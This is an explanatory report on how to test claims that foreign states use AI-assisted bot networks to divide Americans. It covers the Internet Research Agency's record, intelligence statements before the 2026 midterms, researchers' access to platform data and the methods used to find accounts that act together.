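# Evidence that foreign states use AI-powered bot networks to sow political division, and how to check it

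## What the claim says, and the kinds of account involved

"Foreign bots are dividing us" is a claim about influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Governments have run such operations on social media for more than a decade, often through accounts that pose as ordinary citizens of the target country. Since 2023, many operators have also used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to instructions, to write posts and invent the people who supposedly wrote them. Americans often heard the claim from both left and right in 2026, a congressional election year.

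Bolt (2026), in *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda*, gave readers of the conservative site Townhall one version of the claim. The social network X had counted about 200,000 accounts in that farm, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy policy. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, complains that politicians were already losing sight of that proportion. From the other political side, Roginsky (2026), in *These American Companies Are Protecting Russian Bots*, looked at Google searches in the week after Ukraine attacked three data centres of the Russian company Yandex. Searches for "Zelensky" had risen 200 percent and searches for "Free Palestine" had fallen 60 percent, and she suggested that Russian operations had lost the servers they run on. She conceded that nobody could know without data from the technology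 companies. She should have put that concession first, because a Ukrainian strike on a famous Russian company would send people searching for Zelensky with or without bots, and a search trend doesn't identify any accounts.

The sentence bundles five claims, and each needs its own proof:

1. The accounts are inauthentic, meaning that they misrepresent who runs them or why.
2. They act together, behaving more alike than independent users plausibly would.
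3. They use AI.
4. A state is behind them.
5. They had an effect.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. In November 2025 X began showing the country each account operates from, and *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) lists some of the results. "Maga Nadine", with 390,000 followers, was labeled as operating from Morocco, and Republicans Against Trump, with nearly a million, from Austria. These labels don't establish who runs an account or why. The account in Austria could belong to an American who lives there, in which case it may not be fake. The account in Morocco could belong to one person who makes advertising money from angry Americans, which would make it a false persona but not part of a network or a government operation.

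Coordination doesn't require deception either, since campaign volunteers often paste the same message into their own accounts. It also doesn't require AI. The staff of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that posed as Americans around the 2016 election, worked years before usable LLMs existed. The use of AI doesn't show that a state is involved, because a spammer or a domestic campaign can use the same chatbots as a foreign ministry. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The operators it studied included governments, political parties, PR firms, mercenaries and, in one case, contractors linked to the Pentagon.

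A state-backed network can still reach almost nobody. In October 2022, Twitter (now X) released posts from six fake networks aimed at that year's US midterms. Its staff had linked three to China and three to Iran. DiResta counted 705,864 tweets from the six networks, of which 592,333, about 84 percent, got no likes. Her essay defends her own former institution, and likes are a crude measure of influence, but a tweet with no likes is unlikely to have changed an election.

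News reports often establish one or two of the claims and leave readers to assume the rest. In WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), a company that studied the race for governor of Georgia said that accounts it classed as inauthentic posted as many as one in four replies on X during periods that included debate week. The company found such accounts targeting both candidates, and hundreds showed signs of coordination. The report therefore offers a vendor's figure for the first claim and some evidence for the second. Because the figure counts replies, a small number of very active accounts could produce it.

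### Bots, sockpuppets and people who mean it

A bot is an account on which software does most of the posting. For example, an account called GridWatch77 might post a line about electricity prices every twenty minutes, all night, and never reply to anyone. A bot isn't necessarily inauthentic, since an account that posts earthquake alerts and describes itself as automated doesn't deceive anyone.

A sockpuppet is a false persona operated by a person, who often runs many others too. For example, a young man in an office abroad might post as "Dale", a retired electrician in Ohio, and in the same morning as a schoolteacher in Georgia and a veteran in Maine, typing the posts himself.

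A hybrid account falls between these, and a person and a program run it together. For example, software likes and reposts around the clock as "Kayla from Tucson" and drafts her replies. An employee takes over when somebody asks her a difficult question about Tucson.

A sincere user is a real person posting their own views, even if these match or repeat a state's propaganda. For example, a nurse in Atlanta reads that a foreign president bought a yacht with American aid money, believes it, and shares it in anger. Her account is genuine, even though an operation abroad made up the story.

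People commonly call all four kinds of account "bots", partly because a reader sees only a name, a picture and some text, which look the same whoever or whatever produced them. Fowler uses the word in his title for a population he describes as including both software and people abroad posing as neighbours. People also use "bot" as an insult for anyone who repeats a talking point, and as a name for software that never argues with anybody. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation into Russian operators who used bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts, including AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. Because these bots add views rather than comments, someone looking for them among the people arguing in the comments would not find them.

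Calling the nurse a bot is the most damaging of these confusions, because operations depend on people like her. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University describes a Russian campaign, known to researchers as Storm-1516, that works by "narrative laundering". The operators invent a story, post it online, and use social media influencers, much as a marketing company would, to carry it into communities that want to believe it. Real people then repeat it without knowing where it came from. They are wrong about the story, but they don't misrepresent who they are or why they post. An investigator who counts them as part of the network commits a false positive (labelling a sincere user a bot or a foreign agent) and makes the network look far larger than it is.

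The influencers are harder to classify because paid and unpaid ones may post exactly the same words. An influencer who posts under their own name without disclosing that they are paid is a real person with an inauthentic account, because they misrepresent why they are posting. One who repeats the same story unpaid, because it suits their audience, is a sincere user.

### What "sowing division" looks like

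Sowing division means making an existing quarrel worse, regardless of who wins it. An operator can do this by posing as people on both sides. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, published *The #Americans* four days before the 2026 midterms. The report describes accounts on X linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation. One had begun as a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers and was dormant from 2022 to 2024. Graphika thinks the operators bought, hijacked or otherwise repurposed it. It then posted both pro-Trump and anti-Trump material, along with support for the American Communist Party. Another persona, "Josiah Taylor", had 14,700 followers and consistently posted as a conservative, but one of the pro-Trump accounts that boosted him had earlier focused on the war in Gaza.

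The other method is to amplify a grievance that people already have. As DiResta points out, Americans were already in conflict over race and policing when Russian trolls joined the arguments about Black Lives Matter. People were also already worried about data centres' effect on electricity bills before Chinese operators took up the subject. Such an operation may not need to change anyone's mind. Linvill thinks Storm-1516 tries to change what people talk about, which can matter if politicians treat the talk as a guide to what voters think.

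Both methods copy ordinary argument, so the posts they produce look like it. A paid persona would write "My power bill doubled and nobody asked us", but so would thousands of real people, and a reader can't tell them apart by the opinion or the anger. Even a false statement is weak evidence of an operation, because sincere users constantly spread falsehoods. When an operation can be detected, the evidence comes from patterns across many posts, such as a persona whose politics flip from week to week or a dozen accounts that applaud only one another.

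If people treat any view that a foreign network repeats as foreign, they can wrongly dismiss those who hold it sincerely. DiResta thinks some on the left did this with "Russian bots" after 2016, and she saw the same thing starting to happen to opponents of data centres in 2026.

### Who can see what

No single party holds the evidence for all five claims.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What it helps to show | What it often leaves open |
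|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platforms | IP addresses, logins, devices and links between accounts on their own service | That accounts are fake and connected; where the operators are | Who employs the operators; what they do on other platforms |
| AI companies | Prompts, outputs and account details of their own customers | That operators used AI, and sometimes what they planned | Whether anyone read the result; work done with other companies' models |
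| Governments | Records they compel companies to hand over, and messages they intercept | Who gave the orders and who paid | Whether the conclusion is right, since the public rarely sees the evidence |
| Outside researchers | Mostly public posts, but across several platforms | Shared behaviour, personas, themes and visible engagement | Logins, devices, prompts and orders |

Platform data are often inconclusive about who is behind a network. DiResta writes that signals such as IP addresses could make Twitter confident that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. AI companies have a newer and more unusual source of evidence, because operators describe their plans to the chatbot. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a Russian operation used ChatGPT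 to help set up a fake think tank and hire staff who did not know whom they were working for. Researchers could not have seen those requests in the think tank's public posts.

Outside researchers have to rely on smaller clues. In all three groups of accounts that Graphika studied, posts or replies contained full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. This is consistent with an operator in China, but also with anyone else who types English on such a keyboard, so Graphika relies on the accounts' histories as well. Researchers also have less access to data than they once did, and sometimes work without the full text of most posts. Patrick Warren, Linvill's colleague, explains in Jackson and Hendrix that their team mainly counted how many messages about Zelenskyy also contained a word such as "yacht", and read only a sample to check for anything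 odd.

### What officials said before the 2026 midterms

Much of what Americans heard about foreign operations before the 3 November vote came from people describing intelligence they could not show. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* relays a New York Times report of 18 September, based partly on intelligence assessments, that Russia had begun new online operations aimed at the elections and was using AI-generated disinformation in them. A month later, one person familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China was targeting particular races that bore on its relations with the United States, and Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. "Dividing us" describes most of these aims only loosely, since smearing one senator, for example, is a narrower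 aim than setting Americans against each other.

On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, spoke after a classified briefing. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026) reports that Warner said Russia was "going after Democrats", as it had before, while Himes stressed chaos and messages telling voters not to trust their voting machines. The reports differ in how strongly they state the claim about China. Landay quotes Himes as saying there was "no reason to believe" that China was not making "extremely targeted" efforts. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) cites Himes for the claim that the intelligence assessment found China making such efforts, and adds Iran and North Korea.

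Both men belong to the party they described as the target, and neither could give details. Landay got no immediate comment from the White House or the Director of National Intelligence's office. Moscow and Beijing have previously denied meddling. President Trump has rejected the intelligence findings about Russian help in 2016, and in July 2026 he accused China of having tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that he offered no evidence of disrupted elections or miscounted ballots.

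The same article separates influence (shaping what voters, candidates and parties think and do) from interference (disrupting the voting or the count). Himes said there was no sign of even the capability or intent to interfere in 2026, but plenty of influence activity. US agencies found that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns around the 2024 election and that none successfully interfered (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). If "interfered" has its narrow meaning there, the finding leaves open whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind.

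Drozdiak wrote on 15 October that Russia, China and Iran had been using chatbots to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, but that it "wasn't clear" they were then doing so against the midterms. Five days later, a video appeared online that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* calls the video Russia-linked and likely AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The video is good evidence that AI-made material was reaching the campaign. It doesn't settle whether chatbots were being used to plan operations against the midterms, because a video can show signs that AI generated its images but can't show whether AI also chose the target and timing.

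## What investigators showed about the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid people to pose as ordinary internet users. It opened in 2013, was targeting Americans by 2014, and closed in 2023. Researchers know more about it than about any other influence operation on social media. Investigators obtained its internal emails and manuals, the platforms handed over its posts, former employees described the work to reporters, and its founder eventually boasted of it. Later cases usually have only one or two of these kinds of evidence.

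### The company, its money and its staff

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer whose state contracts had earned him the nickname "Putin's chef", founded the agency in July 2013. He also financed the Wagner Group, a private army that fought in Ukraine and Syria. He paid for the agency through Concord, his group of companies. Much of the public evidence about that money comes from a February 2018 US grand jury indictment of the agency, two Concord companies, Prigozhin and twelve other Russians. The BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* prints the full text. According to the indictment, Concord recorded the payments as software support and spread them across about fourteen bank accounts. By September 2016 the monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, then about $1.25 million.

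The $1.25 million a month paid for all of Project Lakhta, Concord's name for a programme that targeted Russians and people in other countries as well as Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice stated in a separate complaint in 2018 that only some of the work was aimed at the United States. The agency employed hundreds of people, and its American department, known internally as the "translator project", had a little over 80 of them by July 2016. The American operation must have cost less than the full sum, and perhaps much less, so people are wrong when they quote that sum, as they often do, as the price of the attack on the 2016 election.

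The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume (2019) covers social media, collects what former employees told reporters about the work. In 2015 about 400 people worked twelve-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms, while managers watched them on CCTV and tracked their clicks and page views. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts each shift. Documents that hackers leaked in 2014 list different quotas, including 50 comments a day on news articles and six Facebook accounts per person. English-language writers could earn up to 65,000 roubles a month, roughly $1,000. Managers penalised anyone who missed a quota or recycled old posts.

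The American department worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and kept a list of US holidays. One former employee told the Russian outlet Dozhd that staff studied tens of thousands of American comments to learn how people argued. Managers forbade staff to promote Russia or Putin, because they thought Americans didn't normally talk about Russia. In June 2014 two employees toured nine states to gather material. They had told the State Department they were part of a group of friends who had met at a party.

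Despite being exposed, the agency posted more after the 2016 election than before it. Its activity rose 238 percent on Instagram and 59 percent on Facebook before the platforms removed its known accounts in the autumn of 2017. It closed in July 2023, days after Prigozhin's failed mutiny with the Wagner Group. He died in a plane crash that August.

### What it posted, and how many people saw it

Most of the basic counts come from the platforms. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report, which the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2019, gives the numbers of accounts and of Facebook and Instagram posts, along with audience estimates for Facebook and Twitter. The tweet total comes from the Senate committee. The count of Instagram reactions comes from the data studies written for that committee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported.

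| Platform | Accounts and pages | Posts | Audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 470 | About 80,000 | 29 million people served posts directly; perhaps 126 million once shares and likes are included |
| Instagram | 170 | About 120,000 | 187 million likes, comments and other reactions |
| Twitter | 3,814 | 10.4 million | 1.4 million people notified of possible contact with an account |

The totals vary a little between documents. The Senate committee, for example, worked from about 61,500 Facebook posts, which came from 81 pages.

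Early news coverage focused on the agency's adverts because Facebook disclosed them first, in September 2017. The agency bought about 3,400 adverts over two years for roughly $100,000, paid almost entirely in roubles. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one. About a quarter of the adverts reached nobody, and 56 percent of the views came after the election. Some adverts invited people to follow the agency's pages, where it could reach them without paying. These figures support the Senate Intelligence Committee's conclusion that paid advertising was not central to the operation.

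The figure of 126 million is often cited too loosely. It comes from Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, who testified to the Senate in November 2017. Facebook estimated that about 29 million people had received the agency's posts directly in their News Feeds over two years. Users spread the posts further by sharing, liking and following, and Stretch's best estimate was that about 126 million people "may have been served" something from one of the agency's pages at some point in that period.

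A post is served when Facebook's software places it in someone's feed, whether or not the person reads it or agrees with it. The 126 million could include both someone who scrolled past a single picture of Jesus and someone who read the agency's posts about police violence every day for a year and believed all of them. The estimate also includes people who received none of the agency's posts until after the election.

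Officials repeated the number with less caution than Stretch had used. The Mueller report says in one passage that the agency "reached" as many as 126 million people, and gives Stretch's own sentence in a footnote. The Senate committee wrote that as many as 126 million Americans "came into contact with" the content.

Engagement figures are better evidence of attention, because a person has to do something to be counted. The committee counted 76.5 million engagements with the agency's Facebook pages, including 30.4 million shares. Nearly a third came from two pages, one against immigration and one for Black audiences. Very little of the engagement was with posts about the candidates. The agency's 1,777 Facebook posts that named Hillary Clinton drew about 1.7 million engagements, equal to about 0.02 percent of the nearly nine billion election-related interactions Americans produced on Facebook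 during the campaign. None of these counts measure changes in opinion, but researchers have since tested whether the agency's tweets caused any.

### How it worked on division

An internal manual from March 2015 gives the goal as destabilising American political life and provoking social tension. Staff were to do this by supporting the most radical users and any movement opposed to the government, so they built audiences on opposing sides. "Being Patriotic" had over 200,000 Facebook followers, and "Secured Borders", an anti-immigration group, had over 130,000. "Don't Shoot Us", which campaigned against police violence, had over 250,000, and "United Muslims of America" had over 300,000.

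The personas mostly agreed with their followers. Warren and Linvill wrote in Clemson's university magazine that professional trolls don't go online to antagonise people. A typical page began by expressing pride in a group's faith, race or region, then added material to make its followers angry once it had attracted them. The "Army of Jesus" page posted devotional messages through late October 2016. On 1 November it claimed that Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it resumed its devotional posts.

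The Senate committee uses the "Army of Jesus" page to argue that counting political posts understates what the agency was trying to do. The argument is right in this case because investigators had other evidence that the agency ran the page. Without such evidence, the same argument would be dangerous, because it could make any page of Bible verses a suspected foreign operation.

The agency aimed both to divide Americans and to influence the election. Clinton or Trump appeared by name in only about 6 percent of its tweets, 7 percent of its Facebook posts and 18 percent of its Instagram posts. But in an internal outline from February 2016, the agency told staff to criticise "Hillary and the rest", except Bernie Sanders and Trump. In September a reviewer reprimanded the employee behind "Secured Borders" for criticising Clinton too little. The agency's left-wing personas also attacked her, and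 promoted Sanders or the Green candidate, Jill Stein. After Trump won, the agency began stirring up the left against him.

The Internet Research Agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that over 66 percent of the agency's Facebook adverts contained a term related to race. That figure alone doesn't show who the audience was, but five of the agency's ten leading Instagram accounts focused on Black issues and audiences, and 96 percent of its YouTube material concerned race and police brutality. Renée DiResta's team, which analysed the data for the committee, found dozens of pages and accounts aimed at Black Americans, compared with one or two for any other ethnic or religious group.

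Some of this work continued offline. A page called "BlackFist" paid an activist about $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park. "Black4Black" offered free promotion to Black-led businesses in Cleveland in return for personal information. In October 2016 the Instagram account "Woke Blacks" argued that Black voters would be better off not voting at all. Young Mie Kim of the University of Wisconsin examined the Facebook adverts and found no comparable attempt to discourage right-wing voters from voting.

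The agency aimed adverts at particular places 1,673 times, and 543 of those were in swing states. Researchers at Oxford and Graphika thought that race explained the pattern better than electoral strategy did, because the adverts usually went to cities with large Black communities or places where Black Lives Matter had been active.

In May 2016 the agency advertised opposing rallies in Houston through two groups it had invented. "Heart of Texas", which promoted Texan secession, advertised a rally against the "Islamification" of the state for 21 May, outside the Islamic Da'wah Center. "United Muslims of America" advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Real people came to both and confronted one another. Richard Burr, then the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the episode at a hearing in November 2017 and said promoting it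 cost about $200.

After the election, the agency again organized opposing rallies. On 12 November 2016 it held one in New York supporting Trump and another called "Trump is NOT my President". Most of its rallies were not paired with an opposing one. The Mueller report counts dozens of rallies, and from June 2016 until the vote almost all concerned the election, often in support of Trump. Using a fake persona, agency staff would announce the event, message the persona's followers and find a volunteer to run it, saying they couldn't attend in person. Attendance ranged from almost nobody to hundreds.

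### Five kinds of account, run mostly by people

In *Troll Factories* (2018), Linvill and Warren worked from a list of accounts that Twitter had tied to the agency. They downloaded the accounts' tweets from June 2015 to December 2017 and sorted the accounts into five types. The 2020 journal version keeps the same types but covers 2009 to 2018. The details below come partly from a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe.

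- **Right Trolls** posed as right-wing Americans and supported Trump.
- **Left Trolls** posed as left-wing Americans, many of them Black activists. They attacked mainstream Democrats, Clinton above all, and supported Sanders before the election.
- **News Feeds** posed as local news services and linked to genuine regional reporting.
- **Hashtag Gamers** did almost nothing except play hashtag games, in which users compete to complete a joke.
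- **Fearmongers** spread a hoax about poisoned turkeys around Thanksgiving 2015.

Two of the five types posted little that was false or divisive. News Feed accounts, for example, posted accurate local news that gave readers no reason for suspicion. Linvill and Warren knew these accounts were part of an operation only because Twitter had already identified them.

The timing of the tweets suggests that the agency had limited staff. Linvill noticed that the left-wing accounts would be busy for one hour and the right-wing accounts the next, as if managers were moving people between them. The busiest day was 6 October 2016, when the agency posted nearly 18,000 tweets, about a dozen a minute. The next day, WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, and Linvill and Warren suspect that the agency knew they were coming. The Senate committee notes that nobody has established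 a clear connection. A single match in timing is weak evidence, especially since the agency also posted more around debates and one was due on 9 October.

Automation played a supporting role. According to the agency's manual, its Twitter staff jointly ran a bot network, using special software to post messages and add followers. They had to maintain the network daily and keep registering new accounts because Twitter kept banning the old ones. The Mueller report describes the network as a way to amplify existing content.

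The personas that Americans interacted with needed people to run them. Employees wrote as "Jenn Abrams", a supposed Trump supporter in Virginia with 70,000 followers, and answered real users as they replied. Reviewers checked that the posts sounded American. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, responded to one of her tweets, and US news outlets quoted the agency's accounts as if they belonged to real Americans. These accounts were sockpuppets, in this report's terms, and a search only for accounts that posted like machines could have missed them.

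"Russian bots" is therefore a poor description of the agency, although the phrase has an understandable origin. In January 2018 Twitter reported that 50,258 automated accounts with Russian connections had tweeted about the election. It counted these separately from the agency's 3,814 accounts. Combining the two figures makes the agency look like a bot network more than ten times the size of its known presence on Twitter.

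### What each kind of evidence could show

Russian journalists found the agency first. In September 2013 *Novaya Gazeta* reported on an office in Olgino, a district of St Petersburg, that had advertised for people to write comments online and offered them free meals. Savchuk and other employees had described the work in detail by 2015. These reports came out before the 2016 election, so nobody can have invented them to explain its result. They also largely agree with the leaked documents, though the quotas differ. But an American couldn't use them to identify which social media accounts in their feed were run from St Petersburg.

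The platforms could supply that list, but they could not name whoever gave the orders. They could count only what they had found, and the Senate committee acknowledged that neither the companies nor the government knew the full extent of the activity.

Prosecutors could obtain private messages, and the indictment quotes one from Irina Kaverzina, an employee. In September 2017 she wrote to a relative that the FBI had caught them and she was covering their tracks. "I created all these pictures and posts," she wrote, adding that Americans believed other Americans had made them. She had no obvious reason to invent this in a message to family. Other evidence connects the accounts to Prigozhin, who funded them. In May 2016, three days before he turned 55, one of the personas persuaded a real American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing the "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday.

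An indictment is an accusation, and this one was never tested at trial. Concord was the only defendant to contest the charges, through American lawyers, while its executives stayed in Russia. In March 2020, weeks before the trial was due, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the case against the two Concord companies, and the judge agreed. Prosecutors argued that Concord was using the case to obtain sensitive evidence while facing no real prospect of punishment. They also said a decision about classified material had limited what they could present.

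The dismissal left the charges against the agency and the thirteen individuals in place. No court had weighed the evidence, so it wasn't an acquittal, though some people took it as proof that the story was false. Because of the dismissal, the public never saw Concord's lawyers cross-examine witnesses or challenge the documents. The indictment is most convincing where evidence from outside the prosecution supports it, as the former employees' accounts do on the office and its methods.

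The Mueller report adds more of the agency's internal documents, including passages from the manual and a spreadsheet of over 100 Americans the agency had recruited through Instagram. Managers collected weekly audience figures and presented them to Prigozhin in meetings at Concord's offices. Prosecutors also selected this material, and parts of it are blacked out. Mueller's team found no evidence that any American had knowingly coordinated with the agency, contrary to a common version of the story. The campaign staff and activists who helped with its rallies thought they were dealing with other Americans.

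The bipartisan Senate committee commissioned two studies of the platforms' data. DiResta's team wrote *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* for New Knowledge, and the Oxford Computational Propaganda Research Project wrote the other with Graphika. Both teams described an effort to polarise Americans. Their agreement is useful evidence of what the posts contained, but it doesn't independently confirm that the accounts belonged to the agency, because both teams relied on the companies for that. If Facebook had mistakenly attributed a genuine Texan page to the agency, both studies could have repeated the error.

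In the indictment, the grand jury noted that Concord had Russian government contracts but did not accuse the government of ordering the work. The committee went further and found that the Kremlin had "tasked and supported" it, citing Prigozhin's closeness to Putin and the fit between the agency's activity and Russia's other operations against the election. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but neither shows that the Kremlin gave an order, and some of the committee's supporting passages are redacted. Readers can check the evidence that the agency ran the accounts far more thoroughly than the evidence that the state directed it.

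Prigozhin denied involvement for years, but in November 2022 he admitted interfering in American elections, and in February 2023 he said of the agency, "I invented it, I created it, I managed it for a long time." He was seeking a bigger public role in Russia at the time, so he had reason to exaggerate his importance. But his claim fits the payments that American prosecutors had described five years earlier, and he had no interest in helping them. Because he presented the agency as his own idea, his statement adds nothing to the Senate committee's findings on the Kremlin's role.

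## Getting the data and finding accounts that act together

Linvill and Warren could sort the Internet Research Agency's accounts into types because Twitter had already identified them. Someone checking a new claim usually has no such list and has to find the accounts by looking for signs of coordination. That takes a very large number of timestamped public posts, which have become much harder to get since 2023.

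### What researchers can still collect

Academics used to collect tweets in bulk through a free research API, which let their programs request posts directly from Twitter's servers. Twitter withdrew the free access in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou works for a British taskforce that wants better access, but neither closure is in dispute.

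Researchers therefore still use old data sets. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) is based partly on tweets about the 2019 British general election. Leonardo Nizzoli's team had collected these through the official API, gathering 11.3 million tweets by nearly 1.2 million users in one month.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines used each month by about a tenth of the EU's population or more. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT as the latest additions, in August 2026. ChatGPT's data could be valuable because operators describe their plans to chatbots, but it isn't clear that researchers could obtain those conversations.

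Researchers apply directly to the platform for access to public posts. The European Commission (2025) requires them to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and collect only the data they need. To get non-public data, they must become "vetted researchers". According to *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, they apply to a national regulator, which sends the platform a request on their behalf if it approves. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

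The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU. A study of fake accounts in the race for governor of Georgia would probably not qualify, even if the same operators targeted Germans too.

The vetted route opened in October 2025 and has been slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is by a team that applied for TikTok data on the first day. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how the procedure would work. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven counts, including data security and proof of independence from commercial interests. Those requirements are reasonable for people who want private records, but if a team with that experience failed, newcomers will probably struggle too.

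A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and none had obtained any data, but that the process was improving. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access on 16 July and gave the company six months, until January 2027, to carry it out.

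Researchers can also use archives of accounts that platforms have suspended. Di Marco and colleagues used one that covers state-backed campaigns from Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. For each campaign, the archive's compilers added a control group of users who had posted the same hashtags at around the same time but had no known part in the operation. The share of suspended accounts varies so much between campaigns that a method that easily finds them in one might be useless in another. After filtering, one Russian network of reposts contained 7 suspended accounts among 10,141, while an Emirati one contained 2,148 among 5,875.

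Archives also contain only the operations that platforms caught. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) warn in *TeleTwin*, a study of Telegram, that this biases the archives towards operations that platforms already know how to detect. A researcher who tests a method on old takedowns may therefore learn only that it finds the most easily detected networks.

### What the US government stopped doing

Outside researchers used to get more help from the US government. By August 2025, the second Trump administration had closed or cut four federal bodies that worked on foreign influence or helped states deal with it (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2025).

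| Body | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated foreign influence operations, including those aimed at elections | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| State Department office on foreign disinformation | Tracked and countered Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
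| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined the intelligence agencies' findings and alerted the public | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard cut it back in August 2025 and moved its core work elsewhere |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped states protect elections | The administration made sweeping cuts |

The administration mainly argued that such offices had policed Americans' speech. In her memo, quoted by CyberScoop (2025), Bondi said that disbanding the task force would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". The State Department office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which Congress had ended in December 2024. In the conservative magazine The Federalist, Rubio (2025) promised that the centre would not return under any name. Conservatives had long objected to it because, as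 Newsday reports, it had sometimes identified American websites and accounts that it thought were amplifying misinformation, particularly about the war in Ukraine.

That objection is serious, because an American who repeats a Russian talking point may well be a sincere user, and a government office that names them can do more harm than a careless researcher can. This is a reason for strict rules about naming Americans, but it doesn't obviously require closing an office that tracks foreign accounts.

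Gabbard's office, ODNI, published her case against the Foreign Malign Influence Center in a *Fact Sheet*. The *Fact Sheet* calls the centre redundant because other intelligence bodies already monitored foreign influence, and estimates that the change would save at least $7 million a year. It also accuses the centre of helping to suppress speech. Its main example is that the centre's predecessor "coordinated" with Twitter and other companies about the New York Post's story on Hunter Biden's laptop, shortly before Twitter removed the story in October 2020. The *Fact Sheet* doesn't quote any request to remove the story, so the example shows contact shortly before the removal but doesn't establish censorship.

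Critics replied to both charges. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* argues that the centre never recommended censoring anyone, and points out that in 2024 it publicised Iran's efforts to damage Trump as well as Russia's efforts to help him. On redundancy, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told the Associated Press that the centre "was supposed to solve for redundancy" by making sense of assessments from across the government. A letter to Rubio that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025) published calls the censorship charge against the State Department office a "baseless conspiracy theory".

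Just Security goes too far when it claims that the cuts ended any meaningful government role. The agencies were still briefing Congress on foreign operations in October 2026, but their communication with the public had weakened. Before the 2024 election, the centre helped alert people to a Russian video that falsely showed postal ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania. In 2026, much of what voters heard about foreign operations was second-hand.

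CISA also withdrew from public view. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency had run a war room in every federal election since 2018 but would be largely absent on 3 November. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency, and *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that this could mean 900 more layoffs.

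### From a list of links to a cluster

Researchers first tried to catch operations by scoring accounts one at a time for bot-like behaviour, work that Stefano Cresci reviewed in *A decade of social bot detection* (2020). Operations that mix software with human staff can defeat that approach, so attention moved to groups. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues set out a general method in *Uncovering coordinated networks on social media* (2021), which connects accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar. The usual steps are these:

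1. List everything each account shared, and when. The items can be links, hashtags, images or reposts.
2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
5. Draw a line between the accounts in each remaining pair, and look for clusters, meaning groups whose members have many more connections to one another than to anyone else.

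A common way to weight an item is to take the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of accounts in the study and n is the number that shared the item. In a study of 10,000 accounts, a front-page story that half of them shared gets a weight of about 0.7, and a link that only ten shared gets about 6.9.

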